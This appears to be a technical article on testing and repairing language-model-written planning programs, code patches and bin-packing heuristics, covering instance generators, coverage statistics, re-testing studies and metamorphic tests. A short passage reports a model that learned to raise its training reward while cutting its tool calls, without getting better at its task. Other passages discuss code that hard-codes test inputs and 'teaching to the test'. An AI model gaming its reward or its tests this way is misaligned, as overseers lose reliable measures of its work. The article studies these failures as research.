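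Z3, a theorem prover from Microsoft, checks the subset formulas. Its input lists every atom that the instance's objects could form, marked true or false for the initial state and again for the goal. Z3 then checks whether the formula is consistent with these facts. If it isn't, Z3 returns a set of statements that contradict each other. For example, if satellite s2 starts with power available in a Satellite instance, the set might consist of the formula and the fact that `(power_avail s2)` is true. The language model gets this set as feedback, which is more useful than a bare rejection.

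Z3 can only check the formula it is given, and people make mistakes in formulas. One of the Spanner formulas is meant to allow at most one spanner at each location between the shed and the gate. In ordinary notation, it is:

```
∀l ∃s ( at(s, l) → ∀u ( at(u, l) → s = u ) )
```

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so any spanner not at l can serve as s. Two spanners can therefore share a location as long as a third is elsewhere. The mistake did no harm here, because another formula in the same list correctly forbids two spanners in one place. Testers can catch such mistakes by writing an instance that the formula should reject and checking that Z3 rejects it.

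In each round, the researchers request 20 instances at each of ten sizes, from 15 to 60 objects in most domains. They then show the model a few failed attempts that together cover every kind of test that failed, and the model rewrites its generator. The rounds continue for ten minutes. Once at least half of the instances are sound, that is, pass every test, the model also gets statistics on how varied they are and how long they took to generate. Without the statistics on variety, the model could eliminate every bug by writing a generator that returns the same correct instance each time.

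### The diversity score and the final filter

The researchers also use variety to choose the final generator. They describe each sound instance by several numbers: the number of objects of each type, the number of initial atoms and goal atoms of each predicate, and a heuristic estimate of how far the initial state is from the goal. They put these numbers on a common scale and merge the ones that rise and fall together. In Blocksworld, for example, putting one block on another changes the counts of three predicates, which would otherwise count as three differences.

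The score is then

*D* = (1/|*N*|) · Σ MPD*ₙ*

where *N* is the set of test sizes and MPD*ₙ* is the mean distance between pairs of instances of size *n*. Comparing only instances of the same size keeps size from passing for variety. A tower of 20 blocks has 19 `on` atoms and a tower of 10 has 9, but the two have the same form.

Because the score relies mostly on counts, it can miss differences in how the atoms combine. In the Satellite subset, every satellite has one instrument on. Which instrument is on determines whether the Python program fails, but it doesn't change the counts. A generator could therefore get a high score while rarely producing the combinations that expose the fault.

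After the ten minutes, the researchers take the generators that returned the most sound instances and keep the most diverse one. Whenever someone uses this generator, each new instance goes through all the tests again, and the generator returns nothing if any test fails. This filter is a stronger safeguard than the earlier test results because it removes every error that the tests can detect, whereas a generator that returned 200 sound instances out of 200 could still have an error rate of about 1.5%.

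### How well the generators worked

Müller and colleagues tried the method on ten competition domains, with and without subset constraints. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, except in Sokoban, where they used the somewhat larger GPT-5.4-mini. The whole experiment cost about $4 in model fees. All 20 selected generators produced only sound instances in testing. The table compares their diversity scores with those of the handwritten competition generators.

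| Domain | Without subset constraints | With subset constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | +837% | −100% |
| Sokoban | +171% | −85% |
| Miconic | +49% | +39% |
| Ferry | +42% | +12% |
| Childsnack | +35% | −45% |
| Spanner | +11% | +4% |
| Satellite | −9% | −15% |
| Rovers | −25% | −3% |
| Transport | −26% | −62% |
| Floortile | −42% | −53% |

Without subset constraints, the new generators were more diverse than the competition generators in six of the ten domains. The large gain in Blocksworld comes from varying the number of towers, which the competition generator usually keeps small. A narrow subset lowers the score. In the Blocksworld subset, all blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower, so all instances of one size have identical counts and the score is zero. The comparison somewhat favors the new generators because the researchers selected them by this score, which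 the competition generators weren't designed to optimize.

The new generators are also much faster than the alternatives. For instances averaging 236 objects, they produced the full competition set for nine domains in two minutes, while the answer set programming method of Grundke and colleagues produced 36% of it in 43 hours. For instances averaging 1,125 objects, the new generators produced nearly all of the set in an hour, and the older method produced none. The older method ran on a different computer and often hit its 4 GiB memory limit, but this can hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

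*NeSIG*, the method based on reinforcement learning, took 26 to 221 seconds for 100 instances, compared with six or seven seconds for the new generators. Its networks also took two to six days to train. Unlike the new method, though, it is designed to produce problems that are hard to solve.

Checking subset formulas slows the new generators on very large instances. With this checking, the hardest set took nine hours, and the Rovers generator produced only 43% of its share. The slowdown matters little for most coverage measurements, which use instances with 100 objects or fewer.

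### The Satellite measurements

Müller and colleagues used two of these generators to compare a Python program generated by Stein and colleagues' method with a graph neural network. The network takes the current state as a graph of objects and their relations, and chooses one action at a time. It follows the method in *On Learning Efficient and Robust Q-Value Functions* by Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), who trained their Satellite network on optimal plans for instances with 5 to 31 objects.

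The researchers tested both at ten sizes from 10 to 100 objects, with 50 instances per size and a one-minute limit for each. They did this once with the general Satellite generator and once with the generator for the subset in which every satellite starts with an instrument on. In an earlier version of the study, at least one satellite had an instrument on, and the researchers did 150 runs per size.

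| Instances | Python program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| General | 80–100% | 80–100% |
| At least one satellite starts with an instrument on (earlier study) | 40–80% | nearly 100% |
| Every satellite starts with an instrument on | drops sharply | nearly 100% |

The drop agrees with what Stein and colleagues had predicted from the code. The 40–80% in the earlier study also fits a fault that depends on the order, since a fault that occurred every time would have brought coverage close to zero.

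The code also suggests that the fault should cause more failures when every satellite is affected. Suppose each satellite has two instruments, the goal needs both, and the program is equally likely to begin with either one. If one satellite starts with an instrument on, the program succeeds half the time. If three satellites do, it has to begin with the right instrument on all three, which happens one time in eight. Real instances are less regular, and a satellite with a single instrument should never trigger the fault. But coverage on this subset still depends on how many satellites and instruments the generator creates.

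Müller and colleagues attribute the program's failures to training data that never included such starts, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the competition generator behind the network's training data also gives every satellite available power at the start. The difference is probably that the network trained on every state along the optimal plans. Those plans switch instruments on, and switching one off is useful only when another instrument on the same satellite needs the power, so the network would have trained on states with several instruments on. The Python program receives only the initial state, and it switches each instrument off before taking the next image.

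The program's results on the general instances also need explaining, because Stein and colleagues had concluded that their perfect-scoring Satellite program solves every instance the usual generator can produce. One possible explanation is that the general instances come from a new generator. Its legality tests must allow instruments that start switched on, because the subset instances have to pass the same tests, so some of the general instances may trigger the same fault.

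That reason does not apply to the earlier study, which used the competition generator for its general instances and still found that the program struggled above 50 objects. A limit of 120 actions may be responsible. The program can need six actions per image: switch the instrument on, turn to the calibration target, calibrate, turn to the image target, take the image and switch the instrument off. A valid plan for more than 20 images can therefore exceed the limit. The earlier study may also have tested a different program from the one that Stein and colleagues reviewed. Rerunning the failed instances without the limit and checking the plans with VAL would show whether the program itself was wrong.

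### What 50 passes out of 50 mean

The failure-rate formula for perfect scores applies directly to one size and one subset. If a program passes all 50 instances, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is

0.05^(1/50) = 94.2%

This bound applies only to instances of that size that the same generator would produce for that subset.

Scores below 100% need an interval on both sides, and with 50 instances it is wide.

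| Solved out of 50 | Coverage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 98% | 89.4–99.9% |
| 40 | 80% | 66.3–90.0% |
| 25 | 50% | 35.5–64.5% |

The difference between 80% at one size and 90% at the next may therefore be due to chance, while a fall from nearly 100% to 50% is not. Measuring smaller differences requires more instances. With 150 per size, as in the earlier study, the interval around 80% is roughly six or seven points either way.

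Picking out the best size after seeing the results is also misleading. If the true success rate were 94.2% at all ten sizes, there would be a 40% chance of a perfect score on at least one. The lower bound is valid for a size chosen in advance, or for all ten sizes if the program passes all 500 instances. In the latter case, the lower bound on the average success rate over the ten sizes is 99.4%, but the rate at any one size could still be as low as 94.2%.

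The tester must also decide how to count instances that the program solves only in some input orders. Running each instance once gives such a program much higher coverage than requiring it to succeed in four orders, as Stein and colleagues do, so the tester should report the rule with the result.

An operator can use the measured rate to estimate how often the program will fail in use. If a quarter of the operator's Satellite instances start with an instrument switched on, and the program solves 40–80% of those and all the others, it will fail on 5–15% of instances overall. This estimate assumes that the operator's instances resemble the generated ones.

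### Subsets can also separate methods that look alike

Müller and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Transport with GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The models received each instance and had to produce a plan for it directly, without writing a program.

On general instances, both models' coverage quickly fell to nearly zero as the number of objects grew. The subset was much easier, with one package, a vehicle already beside it, and a destination one or two roads away. Solving such an instance takes only three or four actions, which are picking up the package, driving once or twice, and dropping it. Everything else in the instance is irrelevant. GPT-5.4-nano stayed below 50% on this subset, while GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 75%. A general test would have suggested that the two were equally bad at larger sizes. In the earlier study, the Python program and the neural network both solved every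 instance in essentially the same subset, so the irrelevant objects did not prevent them from finding solutions.

### What can distort the rate

Unsolvable instances make a program look worse than it is, and the quick solvability check can miss some of them. In Satellite, they can't be the main cause of the program's failures, because the network solved nearly all the instances from the same generator. Other studies can use a search-based planner to make the same check.

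A new generator also has its own restrictions. The new Floortile generator always creates exactly one robot, though nothing required this, so its instances cannot test how a program coordinates two. In the earlier Satellite study, the constrained generator added a suitable satellite for every image in the goal, which made the instances easier than the formula required. The 40–80% therefore applies to unusually well-equipped groups of satellites. Müller and colleagues suggested giving the model feedback on diversity to avoid this, and later did so, but a score based on counts will not detect every such pattern. The tester should list a new generator's restrictions, as with an old one.

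People still choose which subsets to measure. Nine of the ten subsets in the study seem to pick out instances that the competition generators could already produce, at least occasionally. The exception is Satellite, where Stein and colleagues had already described the fault, so the measurement only confirmed it and showed that it was serious. Müller and colleagues propose deriving new subset formulas automatically from instances on which a planner has failed, but someone or something would still have to find the first failure.

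Some of the researchers behind the study also worked on the methods it compares. Stein and Hoffmann worked on the Python programs, and Müller, Gros and Hoffmann worked on the network. The researchers had little reason to exaggerate a fault in a program that two of them helped to create, so the finding is credible. The comparison is weaker evidence of which method is better, because they chose a subset on which they expected the program to fail. The network has weaknesses elsewhere. The best version that Müller, Oster and colleagues tested solved only two thirds of the 2023 competition's Satellite instances within a minute, though many of those instances were much larger.

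## Apply the same checks to ordinary code and optimisation heuristics

For planning programs, a tester can read the generator's code and see which instances it never produces, but most code that language models write has no generator. Instead, someone picks a few inputs, writes down the correct output for each, and accepts the program if its outputs match. That person's choices restrict the tests as a generator's code would, and the restrictions are whatever the chosen inputs have in common.

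Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, give a small example from a programming contest. A program receives three whole numbers from 1 to 10 and must decide whether they are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. One faulty solution works like this:

```
L = list(map(int, input().split()))
print('YES' if sum(L) == 17 else 'NO')
```

It passes all four tests in the suite.

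| Input | Right answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 7 7 | NO | 19 |
| 5 5 7 | YES | 17 |
| 5 6 7 | NO | 18 |
| 7 5 5 | YES | 17 |

The program checks whether the three numbers add up to 17 instead of checking the numbers themselves, so it also answers YES to 5, 4 and 8. The tests miss this because the only two triples in them that should get a NO don't add up to 17. Of the 1,000 possible inputs, 75 add up to 17 and only three of those should get a YES, so the program is wrong on 72, or 7.2%. A simple random generator would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault within 41 inputs. Hand-picked tests can therefore be too few to catch faults that random tests would find.

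Liu and colleagues cite an earlier count of 3,440 such faults in programs that contest websites had accepted. People wrote those programs, so the count is evidence about test suites, not language models. According to Hort and Moonen's *Codehacks* (2025), the earlier researchers ran randomly generated tests on 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems and found wrongly accepted solutions for 43.1% of the problems. If each fault is in a different program, the tests found faults in only about 0.6% of the accepted solutions.

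### Re-testing code that had already passed

EvalPlus (2023) was an early attempt to measure this problem in model-written code. HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short Python problems, had about eight and three tests per problem respectively. EvalPlus used ChatGPT to write new test inputs, then altered those automatically to produce many more. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of tests rose 80-fold and the pass rate fell by 15%.

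Ma and colleagues also took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that relies heavily on random inputs, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming website with its own tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

Other groups have re-tested repairs to real software. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from open-source Python projects. An agent, meaning a model that can edit and run code, writes a patch for each issue, and the patch counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 top-ranked agents and had GPT-5 write tests for relevant lines that no test had run. GPT-5 then made subtly wrong versions of the developers' fix and wrote a test to reject each version that still passed. The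 stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the collected patches, or 19.8%.

One of the issues is a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Their test used the password `secret`, which is already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. Those patches would fail on a password entered as a number. The test leaves out a necessary case, as does a Ferry generator that never puts a car aboard.

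Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, used a similar method on ten agents and rejected 329 patches that had been accepted. That is about 8.5% of the roughly 3,850 accepted patches implied by the agents' scores.

The two studies report considerably different results for the same agent. TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model originally solved 78.8% of the issues. Its score falls to 62.2% under Yu and colleagues' tests but only to 72.4% under Li and colleagues'. Tests that are too strict may explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 issues checked for details of the developers' fix that a correct patch need not share. They corrected these tests before counting rejections. Leaving out the 53 issues altogether gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. Li and colleagues filtered their tests more heavily from the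 start, for example by dropping any test that failed when they rewrote the developers' fix without changing its behaviour.

But the lower figure probably understates the problem. Li and colleagues also ran an older tool, UTBoost, on the same patches. It rejected 129, only 14 of which were among the 329 that their own tool rejected. Together the tools rejected 444 patches, or 11.5%, and the small overlap suggests that a third tool would find more.

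Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, found much smaller drops in pass rate on contest problems, using inputs that a model designed to break particular programs. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. The existing tests were fairly strong, since they rejected about 85% of the programs known to be faulty. The new inputs raised this to 96%.

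| Study | Code that had passed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Solutions to LiveCodeBench problems | 20% (medium), 40% (hard) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 patches from 30 agents | 19.8% |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,850 patches from ten agents | 8.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Contest solutions from five model set-ups | 2–7% |

The share depends at least as much on the old and new tests as on the models, so none of these figures is a general error rate for model-written code. But four groups using different methods all found accepted programs that were wrong.

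Li and colleagues also examined why wrong versions of the developers' fixes passed. In 43 of the 77 issues they sampled, the tests covered too few inputs, and in 15 they missed an alternative path through the code. In another 13, the tests ran the right code but checked too little of the result. For example, one test turned the pages of a document into a plain list before comparing them, so it did not check whether the program returned proper page objects. Planning largely avoids this last problem because VAL checks the whole plan.

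### Why more random tests stop helping

Ma and colleagues measured how many contest programs known to be faulty were caught by random tests as they added more tests. On problems from the website AtCoder, 100 random tests per problem caught 83% of the faulty programs. Fifty tests designed using people's correct and incorrect solutions caught 94%.

They explain the levelling-off by the similarity of the tests. If the average test catches a fault with probability *p* and the tests' results have an average correlation ρ, then *n* tests are worth only about

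*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so the detection rate approaches 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ). With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, for example, endless tests are worth 20 independent ones and catch 88% of the faults.

If a generator can produce an input that triggers a program's fault, independent random inputs from it will eventually expose that fault. A lasting plateau across many programs therefore means that, for some faults, the generator cannot produce a triggering input or almost never does.

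### Collecting inputs that break programs

Codeforces, a programming contest website, awards points for finding these missing inputs. During a contest, participants can try to "hack" a rival's program that has already passed the initial tests by submitting an input they think will make it fail. They lose points if the program handles the input correctly.

Hort and Moonen collected the results through the website's programming interface. Of 1,002,339 attempted hacks, 393,382 (39%) succeeded. About 15% of attempts used an input that broke the problem's rules, so even motivated people often fail to write a valid input. The interface shortens long inputs, which made 104,765 of the successful hacks impossible to reproduce. The remaining 288,617 cover 5,578 problems and form the Codehacks dataset. The website doesn't allow automated collection of the programs, so Hort and Moonen matched the hacks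 against an older dataset and recovered only 2,196 programs.

Codehacks has its own restrictions as a test set. The longest inputs a problem allows are the most likely to be missing, and those are often needed to make a slow program run out of time. A program that passes every test in Codehacks could still be far too slow.

Language models can now do much of this hacking. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 1,046 programs that had passed a website's standard tests before another user broke them. With one attempt per program and without running any code, Claude Opus 4.8 produced legal inputs that broke 67% of them.

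Such a search is worth doing even when it finds nothing. Suppose that 20% of accepted programs are faulty and a search exposes 67% of the faulty ones. If it finds no failing input, the chance that the program is faulty drops to

(0.2 × 0.33) / (0.2 × 0.33 + 0.8) ≈ 8%

This is optimistic, because the 67% comes from faults that somebody had already managed to find.

### Evolved bin-packing rules on other kinds of instance

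Optimisation heuristics are quick rules for finding good but not necessarily perfect solutions. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin straight away. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Best Fit, a standard human-written rule, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a bin-packing rule and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the versions that score best on training instances. The resulting rules beat Best Fit on new instances with the same distribution of item sizes.

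Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, used 6,064 instances from 12 datasets to compare five evolved rules, three from FunSearch and two from a later method, with five rules written by people. Every rule always produces a legal packing, so there are no outright failures to count. The study instead measured how many bins each rule used above a lower bound, as a percentage. The lower bound is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. The table shows this percentage for Best Fit and for FSW, a rule that FunSearch evolved on item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution (a bell-like curve that can lean to one side).

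| Instances | Best Fit | FSW |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, 1,000 items | 4.63% | 3.66% |
| Same distribution, 5,000 items | 4.14% | 0.69% |
| Same distribution, 10,000 items | 4.00% | 0.37% |
| The 12 datasets, on average | 5.85% | 113.21% |

FSW improves as instances grow, even though its training instances had only 5,000 items. On other kinds of instance, it uses more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. Like the planning programs, it handles larger instances much better than different kinds of instance.

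Some rules did carry over. FS1, another FunSearch rule, ranked second overall, behind Best Fit. One rule from the later method ranked fourth overall and was the best on a Weibull dataset whose settings differed from those of its training data. FS2, which FunSearch evolved on the same kind of training instances as FS1, ranked first outright on one dataset but eighth overall. As with the Delivery programs, rules with the same origin had different limits.

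Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, read the rules' code to find out why they work. FS1 evolved on items with sizes from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. Its 11 conditions reduce to two steps. If an item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin, the rule puts it in the fullest such bin. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be an empty one. It never leaves a gap between these limits, because almost no item would be small enough to fill it.

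This reasoning assumes that many more items will come and that few of them will be small. Either assumption can be broken with a tiny probe, and the results follow directly from the code:

- Two items of sizes 70 and 65 fit into one bin with 15 units to spare. FS1 avoids that gap and opens a second bin. Best Fit uses one.
- With 180 items of size 10, FS1 stops filling each bin after 12 items, because a thirteenth would leave 20 units. It uses 15 bins where Best Fit uses 12.

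Herrmann and Pallez also found the effect of the first assumption in their experiments. FS1 uses about 2% fewer bins than Best Fit on instances with 500 items, but Best Fit is better on average on instances with fewer than 90 items. The weakness appears on small instances, so testing only on increasingly large ones would have missed it.

The fixed limits of 7 and 21 may also explain why FS1 carried over so well. Several of the 12 datasets have bins with a capacity of 10,000 or more. Gaps between 7 and 21 units are rare in such bins, so FS1 behaves almost exactly like First Fit, an old rule that puts each item in the first bin with enough room.

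Sim and colleagues retuned the numbers in the evolved rules on the original kinds of instance, and the results on the 12 datasets barely changed. Herrmann and Pallez instead turned the two limits into adjustable settings and chose new values for each distribution. The best version of this simple rule beat all the evolved rules on the distributions they tried, including the ones those rules had evolved on. The margins on those were only 0.7% over FS1 and 0.1% over FSW, and may partly reflect choosing the settings after seeing the results. The main idea in FS1 therefore carries over to other distributions if the numbers are adjusted, though it still does badly when there are few items.

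Reading the code worked much less well for FSW. Its last line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, and Herrmann and Pallez could not predict the effect from the formula. They had to log FSW's choices item by item to discover that it avoids leaving gaps below about 20 units, a number that appears nowhere in the code. Manual review works better for programs made of loops and conditions than for scoring formulas.

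### Tests that do not need the right answer

VAL can check a plan for an instance that nobody has solved before. Ordinary code often has no such tool, so a tester who invents a new input may not know what the program should return.

Among ordinary code, contest problems are the most like planning. Shi and colleagues rely on a validator that rejects illegal inputs, a checker that judges outputs, and a trusted solution. They try to break the validator and checker before using them, for instance by giving the validator unusual but legal inputs to see whether it wrongly rejects them. Most software has no trusted solution, so Liu and colleagues have a language model write several repaired versions of the program, then look for inputs on which the repaired versions disagree with the original. For each such input, the method takes the most common answer that differs from the original's as correct.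 It excludes the original's answer because many of the repaired versions keep the original fault and would win an ordinary vote. The method is still unreliable, scoring between 41% and 51% on a scale that combines missed faults and false alarms, where 100% is perfect.

Property-based testing is one of two older software-testing techniques that don't require a known answer. A property-based test states a condition that every correct output must meet and checks it on many generated inputs. For a sorting function, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. For bin packing, every item must be in exactly one bin, and no bin may exceed its capacity. These conditions are enough to check that a sort is correct, but a packing that meets them may still use more bins than necessary.

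A metamorphic test changes an input in a way whose effect on the output is known, then compares the two outputs. The planning probes can be turned fairly directly into tests of this kind.

| Planning probe | Metamorphic test | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| New object names | Multiply all item sizes and the bin capacity by ten | Same number of bins |
| New input order | Reorder the three contest numbers | Same answer |
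| Start partway through a plan | Sort a list that is already in order | No change |
| New goal | Sort a list of numbers in descending order | The ascending list, reversed |

The test in the first row exposes a fault in FS1. FS1 puts items of sizes 70 and 65 in two bins of capacity 150, but it puts items of sizes 700 and 650 in one bin of capacity 1,500, because the gap is now 150 units and the rule accepts it. Changing the unit of measurement should make no difference, so the tester can see the fault without working out the best packing for either instance.

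A metamorphic test finds only the faults that its change to the input can reveal. Reordering the three numbers never exposes the fault in the contest program above, because the sum stays the same. A better test starts from an accepted triple, adds 1 to one number and subtracts 1 from another. For example, 5, 5, 7 becomes 4, 6, 7. The answer should change from YES to NO, but the faulty program answers YES both times.

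Tests can also reject good programs. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, examined 114 coding tasks that six models had all failed. Some failures were real oversights, as in one task where every model's program converted the files in a folder but ignored those in its subfolders. In others, the instructions left a choice open, such as the column names in an output file, and the tests accepted only one option. Before counting a failure, the tester should check that the instructions require the expected answer.

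### Oversights and programs that fit the tests

The sum program is narrow by oversight. Its author had a general method in mind, and the method was wrong. A program can also be narrow because it was built around the visible tests, like this one:

```
L = list(map(int, input().split()))
print('YES' if L in ([5, 5, 7], [7, 5, 5]) else 'NO')
```

It passes the same four tests by listing the two test inputs that should get a YES. It fails on 5, 7, 5, the only accepted order missing from the tests.

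| | Checks the sum | Lists the tested inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all 1,000 inputs | 92.8% | 99.9% |
| Reorder an accepted triple | Passes | Fails |
| Move 1 between numbers in an accepted triple | Fails | Passes |

The program that only lists the tests has the higher success rate, because the correct answer for nearly every possible input is NO. A random sample would therefore make it look like the better program. You can detect the problem by reading its code, where the only constants are test inputs, or by slightly changing a test that it passes.

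Held-out tests usually catch this kind of program, provided they include cases that are not on its list. They miss an oversight when neither they nor the visible tests include a case that exposes it. The planning programs with perfect coverage were not lists of memorised plans, and their faults look like oversights that the examples were too uniform to reveal.

For repository patches, the cause is harder to establish. Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the patches they rejected and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 that fixed the main case but missed others. They suggest that training models to pass tests encourages them to "teach to the test". That is possible, but ordinary coding mistakes would produce the same two kinds of fault.

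Deng and colleagues saw a model learn to raise its score without improving at its task, which was to judge whether programs were correct. In training, 85% of the programs were faulty. When they rewarded only the right verdict, the model went from about five tool calls per program to fewer than one. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They fixed this by giving most of the reward for an input that broke the program.

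The evolved bin-packing rules fit neither description well. FunSearch kept whichever rule used the fewest bins on its training instances, so a rule that exploited the absence of small items was doing what the search selected for. Exploiting that absence becomes a fault only when someone uses the rule on items of other sizes.

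## Repair the program, guard it or prove its scope

Suppose a Ferry program solves every instance from the usual generator but fails when a car starts aboard the ferry. Its owner can correct the code, check each plan and reject wrong ones before the crew uses them, or prove which instances the program solves and use it only for those. Most owners will want a combination, because a corrected program can still have other faults, and a proof covers only the instances that meet its conditions.

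### Repair with failing probes

The simplest repair is to add the failing probe to the debugging tasks and restart the correction loop. Stein and colleagues mention automatically extending the debugging tasks as future work.

Their rule for choosing a program prefers the later version in a tie, which is too lenient for accepting repairs. If a program solves six ordinary tasks but fails one probe, a later version that solves the probe but fails one of the ordinary tasks also solves six of the seven, so it replaces the earlier one. A repaired program should have to solve every old debugging task and every probe, and then pass all the evaluation tasks again.

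With only one probe, the model may also fix too little. In the earlier Ferry probe, c1 starts aboard at l1 and has to go to l2. Code that always sails the ferry before unloading the car solves this probe, but it fails when c1's destination is l1, because the ferry cannot sail from l1 to l1.

The owner should therefore keep some probes unseen and vary the carried car's destination, the number of other cars, and which car comes first in the loop. Müller and colleagues' method can produce such instances from a formula that requires the ferry not to be empty. If the program passes 59 out of 59, its failure rate on instances from this generator is below 5% with 95% confidence. If it fails one and the model uses that failure to correct the code, that probe becomes a debugging task, and the final check needs new probes.

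Another kind of repair leaves the old code alone and turns the unusual instance into an ordinary one first:

```
def get_plan_any_start(objects, init, goal):
    first = []
    place = next(a[1] for a in init if a[0] == 'at-ferry')
    for atom in [a for a in init if a[0] == 'on']:
        car = atom[1]
        first.append(f'(debark {car} {place})')
        init = (init - {atom}) | {('at', car, place), ('empty-ferry',)}
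    return first + get_plan(objects, init, goal)
```

This code puts the carried car ashore, updates the initial state to match, and calls the old program. The old program receives an instance with every car on land, so the earlier evidence about it still applies. If no car is aboard, the old program runs as before. The plan may be a few actions longer than necessary, since the ferry may have to come back for the car.

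The same idea works for Satellite, where first switching off every instrument restores the usual starting state, but not for Spanner, because a man who starts halfway along the path cannot return to the shed.

The new code can handle a goal for the ferry's position in a similar way. It removes that atom from the goal, runs the old program, and adds a final `sail` if the ferry is in the wrong place. This is safe because sailing does not move cars on land. A goal that leaves a car aboard is harder to handle, because the old program must first accept a goal in which that car has no destination.

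### Check every plan and keep a planner in reserve

An owner who cannot repair a program, or does not trust the repair, can run it inside a guard:

1. Check the instance against the conditions that the program needs. If it is illegal, report the error. If it is legal but breaks one of the conditions, go to step 4.
2. Run the program with a time limit.
3. Give the plan to VAL, and use it if VAL accepts it.
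4. Otherwise, run a search-based planner and check its plan with VAL too.
5. If the planner finds nothing in time, report that there is no plan.

VAL stops an invalid plan at step 3, whatever the program does wrong. The check at step 1 saves time on instances that the program would fail anyway, and it catches mistakes in the instance itself, which VAL cannot do. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa et al., 2026) describes one such mistake in the 2023 competition's training tasks for Floortile. The initial state marked a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could move there. VAL would accept a plan that used this move, because it takes the initial state as given.

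The reserve planner helps more in some domains than in others. Stein and colleagues ran one that solved 95% of their tasks on average within 45 seconds, including all the Ferry tasks. In Spanner, it solved only 15% in that time and 59% in half an hour. If one in ten Spanner instances needed the planner, and it solved 59% of those in half an hour, about 4% of all Spanner instances would still have no plan.

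The guard also makes solving slower. Murray and colleagues report Ferry times of 0.19 seconds for the program and 19 seconds for the planner. If 5% of instances needed the planner, the average would rise to about 1.1 seconds. That is still fast, but a user who needs every answer within a second would notice the delay.

A guard does not make the program more general. If the program solves a share *q* of instances and the planner solves a share *r* of the rest, the whole system solves

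*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*

The planner raises the total without changing *q*, so an owner who reports only the total could describe a system as solving 100% of instances when the program fails on a third of them. Both numbers are worth reporting, and so is the share of instances that reach step 4. If this share suddenly rises, the program is probably receiving a new kind of instance. Each instance that the program fails and the planner solves can also be used as a probe for the next repair.

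### Use the model's code only to guide a search

A language model can also write a smaller part of the planner, where its mistakes cannot produce an invalid plan. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions separate a state from the goal. Their planner starts at the initial state, tries every action whose preconditions hold, and continues from whichever new state has the lowest estimate until it finds one that meets the goal. Every plan it returns is valid because the search takes only legal steps and checks the goal itself. A bad estimate wastes time by sending the search in the wrong direction.

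For each domain, the model wrote 25 heuristics, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training tasks. They tested the selected heuristics on 720 tasks from eight domains of the 2023 competition, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Many of these tasks were far larger than the training tasks.

| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |
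| FF, a standard heuristic for any domain | Python | 243 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Best of six standard heuristics | C++ | 324 |

Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport account for most of the gain over FF in the Python planner. In Floortile, DeepSeek's heuristic solved four tasks and FF solved ten. The Python planner does not support Ferry or Satellite, so the study does not cover them.

Like an action policy, a heuristic receives intermediate states as well as initial ones, so a Ferry heuristic has to handle states with a car aboard even when every training task starts with an empty ferry. If the heuristic ignores a goal for the ferry's position, the search may take longer but can still find a plan that meets the goal.

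The planner can still fail on solvable instances. The heuristic may crash on an unexpected input, or it may give a solvable state an infinite estimate, which usually makes a planner discard that state. Corrêa and colleagues tell the model to avoid infinite estimates for solvable states, but they check this only by running the training tasks.

The main drawback is that heuristics still require search. A simple loop can deliver a thousand cars without any search, while the best heuristics here left almost half of the tasks unsolved. Heuristics make more sense in domains such as Sokoban, where no simple strategy exists. Even there, DeepSeek's heuristic solved only 30 of the 90 tasks, one fewer than FF.

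*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea to problems that are hard to write in PDDL. Both the heuristic and the problem's rules are written in Rust. Errors in the code for the rules can make the plans invalid, so that code needs its own tests.

### Prove that the program solves every accepted instance

VAL checks one plan at a time. In their paper on machine-checked proofs, Stein and colleagues instead have a model prove that a program's plans are valid for every instance in a stated set. The proof replaces the manual review in their earlier work. Lean's kernel, a small proof-checking program, verifies the proof step by step.

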